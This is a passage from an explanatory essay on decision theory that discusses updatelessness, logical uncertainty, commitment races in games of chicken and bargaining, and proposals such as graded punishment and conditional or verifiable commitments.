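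An agent that has not worked out the digit can treat it much like a coin. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them as it runs. As long as late digits of pi are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to assign about 10% to the claim that a particular one is a 7. An agent with beliefs like these thinks odd and even are equally likely, so it again expects to gain $4,950 from being a payer.

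The difference is that the coin could have landed heads, whereas an even digit could never have been odd. An agent that pays after calculating the digit does so for the sake of a mathematically impossible outcome. An argument in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggests that a consistent agent has to pay anyway. Before it knows the digit, the agent could write a program to face Omega in its place and give the program all the computing power it needs. It then only has to decide whether the program pays. Having the program pay amounts to taking a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, and anyone who thinks the two equally likely should take that bet. To always agree with the program it would have written, the agent must pay even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

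A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* questions whether Omega's condition makes sense. If the digit is odd, Omega must work out what the agent would have done after checking the digit and finding it even, which cannot happen if the agent checks correctly. Omega would have to imagine that the calculation had gone wrong, or that the agent never checked and Omega lied to it.

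The agent also cannot choose in advance a response to every theorem it may one day prove, as it could for the two sides of a coin. It has to leave such choices to a later self that knows more mathematics. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* learns to trust its later beliefs more than its current ones. As with conditionalization, though, an agent can trust a later belief completely and still keep to an earlier policy rather than act on that belief.

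A reader suggested to Martín Soto, a researcher who has worked on these problems with Demski, that an agent should update on computations but not on observations. Such an agent pays the driver in the desert and pays Omega in Nesov's original problem, but refuses to pay in the version with pi once it has worked out the digit. It never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Refusing would leave it worse off if people often made offers like the one about pi, but the reader doubted that they do.

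Soto objects that the line between computation and observation is hard to draw, citing Quine's attack on the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of experience, though he allows that this may not matter in practice. His more serious worry is that situations like the pi case may be common in bargaining, because a bargainer learns a great deal about the other side just by thinking. Alice might refuse to let the sight of the oncoming car affect her choice. But if she worked out by reasoning alone that its driver would dare, the proposed rule would have her swerve, and a driver who foresaw this would dare. She cannot count on other people not to exploit this. Nor can she bind herself only in the cases where thinking would harm her, since she would have to do so before she had done the thinking. The reader was willing to accept some losses of this kind in return for a rule that never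 punishes thinking.

### A race to commit

So far only Alice has had a commitment to choose. Now suppose that she and Bob can both commit to daring, before either learns what the other has done. A driver who has not committed gives way to one who has, and two uncommitted drivers both swerve. If Bob commits with probability r, committing is worth −10r to Alice, and waiting is worth

−r − 0.5(1 − r).

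Committing is better for a driver when r, the chance that the other driver commits, is below 1 in 19, or about 5%. If each driver thinks the other has a 2% chance of committing, each expects to lose 0.2 by committing and 0.51 by waiting, so both commit and each loses 10.

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that races like this threaten all agents that choose solely by expected consequences and do not care whether somebody set up their present options maliciously. Such agents give in to credible threats, and they make threats whenever they expect others to give in, so each gains by committing first. Bob's commitment comes first if Alice takes it into account when she chooses, regardless of the order in time, and she can do this just by predicting what he is likely to do. Each of them therefore has a reason to commit after very little thought, although both would do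 better if they learned more beforehand.

Kokotajlo worries about AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying and later discover that they mean different things by it. He mentions two standard rules for dividing gains, which can give different splits. For example, two firms might have $10 million to share, of which the second can use at most $5 million. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two gains, which gives each firm $5 million. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each firm the same fraction of the most it could get, or about $6.7 million for the first and $3.3 million for the second. If the first firm has vowed to fight anyone who leaves it less than $6.7 million, and the second has vowed to fight anyone who leaves it less than $5 million, they will fight, even though each only meant to stand up to bullies. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then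 on, and was later glad that he had not really been able to commit to anything.

Open-mindedness doesn't obviously end the race. In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, Kokotajlo points out that people could compete to shape each other's awareness instead. Suppose Bob does something outrageous, and Alice realizes for the first time that such drivers exist. She revises her prior to take them seriously and gives way. Defenders of her policy reply that Bob can gain only by making her aware of things she would have wanted to consider from the start. This is reassuring if she revises her prior well, but Bob chooses which possibilities to bring to her attention, and a frightening stunt may lead her to overestimate how many drivers are like him.

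### Choosing what to respond to

Soto accepts Yudkowsky's point that an updateless agent need never refuse to learn, but he argues that the problem returns if Alice learns everything first and then decides which facts to act on. If that decision depends on what she has learned about Bob, then Bob can still influence it. If it doesn't, it rests on her prior and is only as good as that prior. Letting her acts depend on a fact allows her to respond well to it but also allows other people to use it to steer her, and she has to weigh these effects before she knows what the fact will be.

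Soto formally models a commitment as a set of facts to which the agent will not respond. In his sense, an agent "updates" on a fact if it would have acted differently had the fact been different, so even an updateless gambler updates on a racing tip. Suppose Alice may learn whether the other car dares, whether the road is icy and whether her brakes work. She can commit to ignoring any combination of these, from none to all three, which gives her eight possible commitments. Ignoring both the car and the ice is more updateless than ignoring the car alone. But ignoring only the car is neither more nor less updateless than ignoring only the ice, because under each commitment she still responds to a fact that she ignores under the other. Her options therefore don't form a single scale from updating to not updating on which she could pick a sensible middle.

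A real agent might learn any of infinitely many facts. There are more sets of facts than computer programs, so no agent could specify most of the commitments. Alice also can't list everything she might learn, so she has to adopt a general procedure, such as ignoring whatever another driver does to influence her, without knowing how it will apply in every case. If she tried to work that out in advance, she could learn something she would have preferred to ignore.

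Soto concludes that no rule can settle which facts an agent should respond to independently of that agent's beliefs. Agents with different priors will adopt different policies, and these may clash. He doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem, because it would make each side better both at finding agreements and at getting round them, just as a stronger Go player is no more likely to beat a copy of himself. It doesn't follow that clashes would be frequent. Soto thinks it likely that almost all deliberation is safe in practice, and that agents can avoid much of the trouble by using what they already know about their actual circumstances.

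### Punishing bullies just enough

Yudkowsky doubts that sensible agents would get into commitment races. Suppose two people must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing, and one demands $6 when the other thinks $5 is fair. Yudkowsky, if he were responding to this demand, would accept with a probability of slightly less than 5/6. The person demanding $6 would then get slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, and would have done better to ask for half, no matter how early they committed to the demand.

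| Demand | Agree with a probability just under | Demander expects just under | Responder expects about | Responder gets by always agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 | $4 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5 | $1.25 | $2 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 | $1 |

In each case the occasional refusals cost the responder less than a dollar on average. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) reaches a similar result in an economic model where the proposer is tempted to choose policies that suit himself. If the responder can commit to rejecting proposals often enough when she is uninformed, he makes more moderate ones, and in some examples both end up better off.

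The same idea protects Alice from much of the damage of a mistaken prior, because she can match only some dares. A normal driver loses 1 by swerving and 10 in a crash, so an 11% chance of a crash is enough to deter him. If she commits to answering a dare with a dare 11% of the time, using a random draw he cannot foresee, she still gets 0 from normal drivers. Against reckless drivers, she loses 0.89 × 1 + 0.11 × 10 = 1.99 on average.

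| Drivers who are reckless | Alice always dares | Alice answers 11% of dares with a dare | Alice always gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.20 | −0.04 | −1 |
| 10% | −1.00 | −0.20 | −1 |
| 30% | −3.00 | −0.60 | −1 |
| 60% | −6.00 | −1.19 | −1 |

The milder commitment beats giving way as long as fewer than about half of drivers are reckless, so Alice can gain from it even if she badly misjudges how many are. But she must be willing, one time in nine, to drive at a car she can see will not turn. The other driver must also estimate that probability accurately, since he would dare if he mistook the 11% for 9%.

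In bargaining, the method requires a view of what is fair, and the two firms disagree about that. Each would turn down the other's terms some of the time, so they would lose some deals instead of fighting to the end, but each would still see itself as the victim. Wei Dai, who had been thinking about the problem since 2009, did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's treatment of one game into a general theory of choice. Yudkowsky agreed there was a basic difficulty he could not resolve and said he had been describing properties a solution would need.

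### Commitments with conditions

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI [artificial superintelligence] can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post, combines graded punishment with a rule that each side should settle its own commitment before examining the other's. Neither side then gains by committing early, because the other will not look until it has committed too.

In the post's example, two sides each claim 51% of a pie and start with half. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. They end up with 47% each, since 49 − 0.5 × (51 − 47) = 47. Without the second penalty, a side could claim 70% at no risk, because it would still keep 49% if the other resisted. The scheme wastes only 6% of the pie in this example, but larger overlaps waste much more. Two claims of 60% would leave each side with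 20%, and two claims of two thirds would leave nothing.

In April 2025, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. A side could add an exception to its commitment, under which it gives way to anyone who committed irrevocably without knowing about the exception. This seems harmless, because the exception can't have encouraged people who didn't know about it. But if many people add it, committing blindly becomes advantageous after all and the race starts again. The author still thought that graded punishment might stop small overlaps from escalating.

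A party can also make its commitment depend on what the other side commits to. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes earlier work by Kalai and colleagues on the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same payoffs as the twin case. If each player commits to cooperating on condition that the other does so too, mutual cooperation becomes stable, because a player who withdrew would lose the other's cooperation. Showing what one has committed to is difficult, however. Players may have to reveal their commitments in full or, if they are programs, their source code, and commitments that different people wrote may be incompatible. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that the other side may be unable to inspect all of the code, and that someone may change it afterward.

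Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that the other side can check afterwards by observing the game. They look for "safe Pareto improvements", changes to a game that are certain to leave every player better off. In one method, the players first promise how they will play the real game for each pair of moves they might announce, and then announce their moves. For example, Alice and Bob could promise that if they both announce a dare, they will do something milder than crash.

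They would have to choose the milder outcome carefully. Suppose they promised to toss a coin for who swerves if both announced a dare. Each would then lose only 0.5 on average when both dared, so announcing a dare would be best whatever the other announced. Someone who would have won the road under the old rules would be worse off, so the change would not be safe. Proofs of safety therefore usually assume that people play games with the same structure in the same way, and the milder game has to keep the structure of the original. If that assumption holds, Alice and Bob can make such a promise early, because it does not depend on either's guess about how the other will play.
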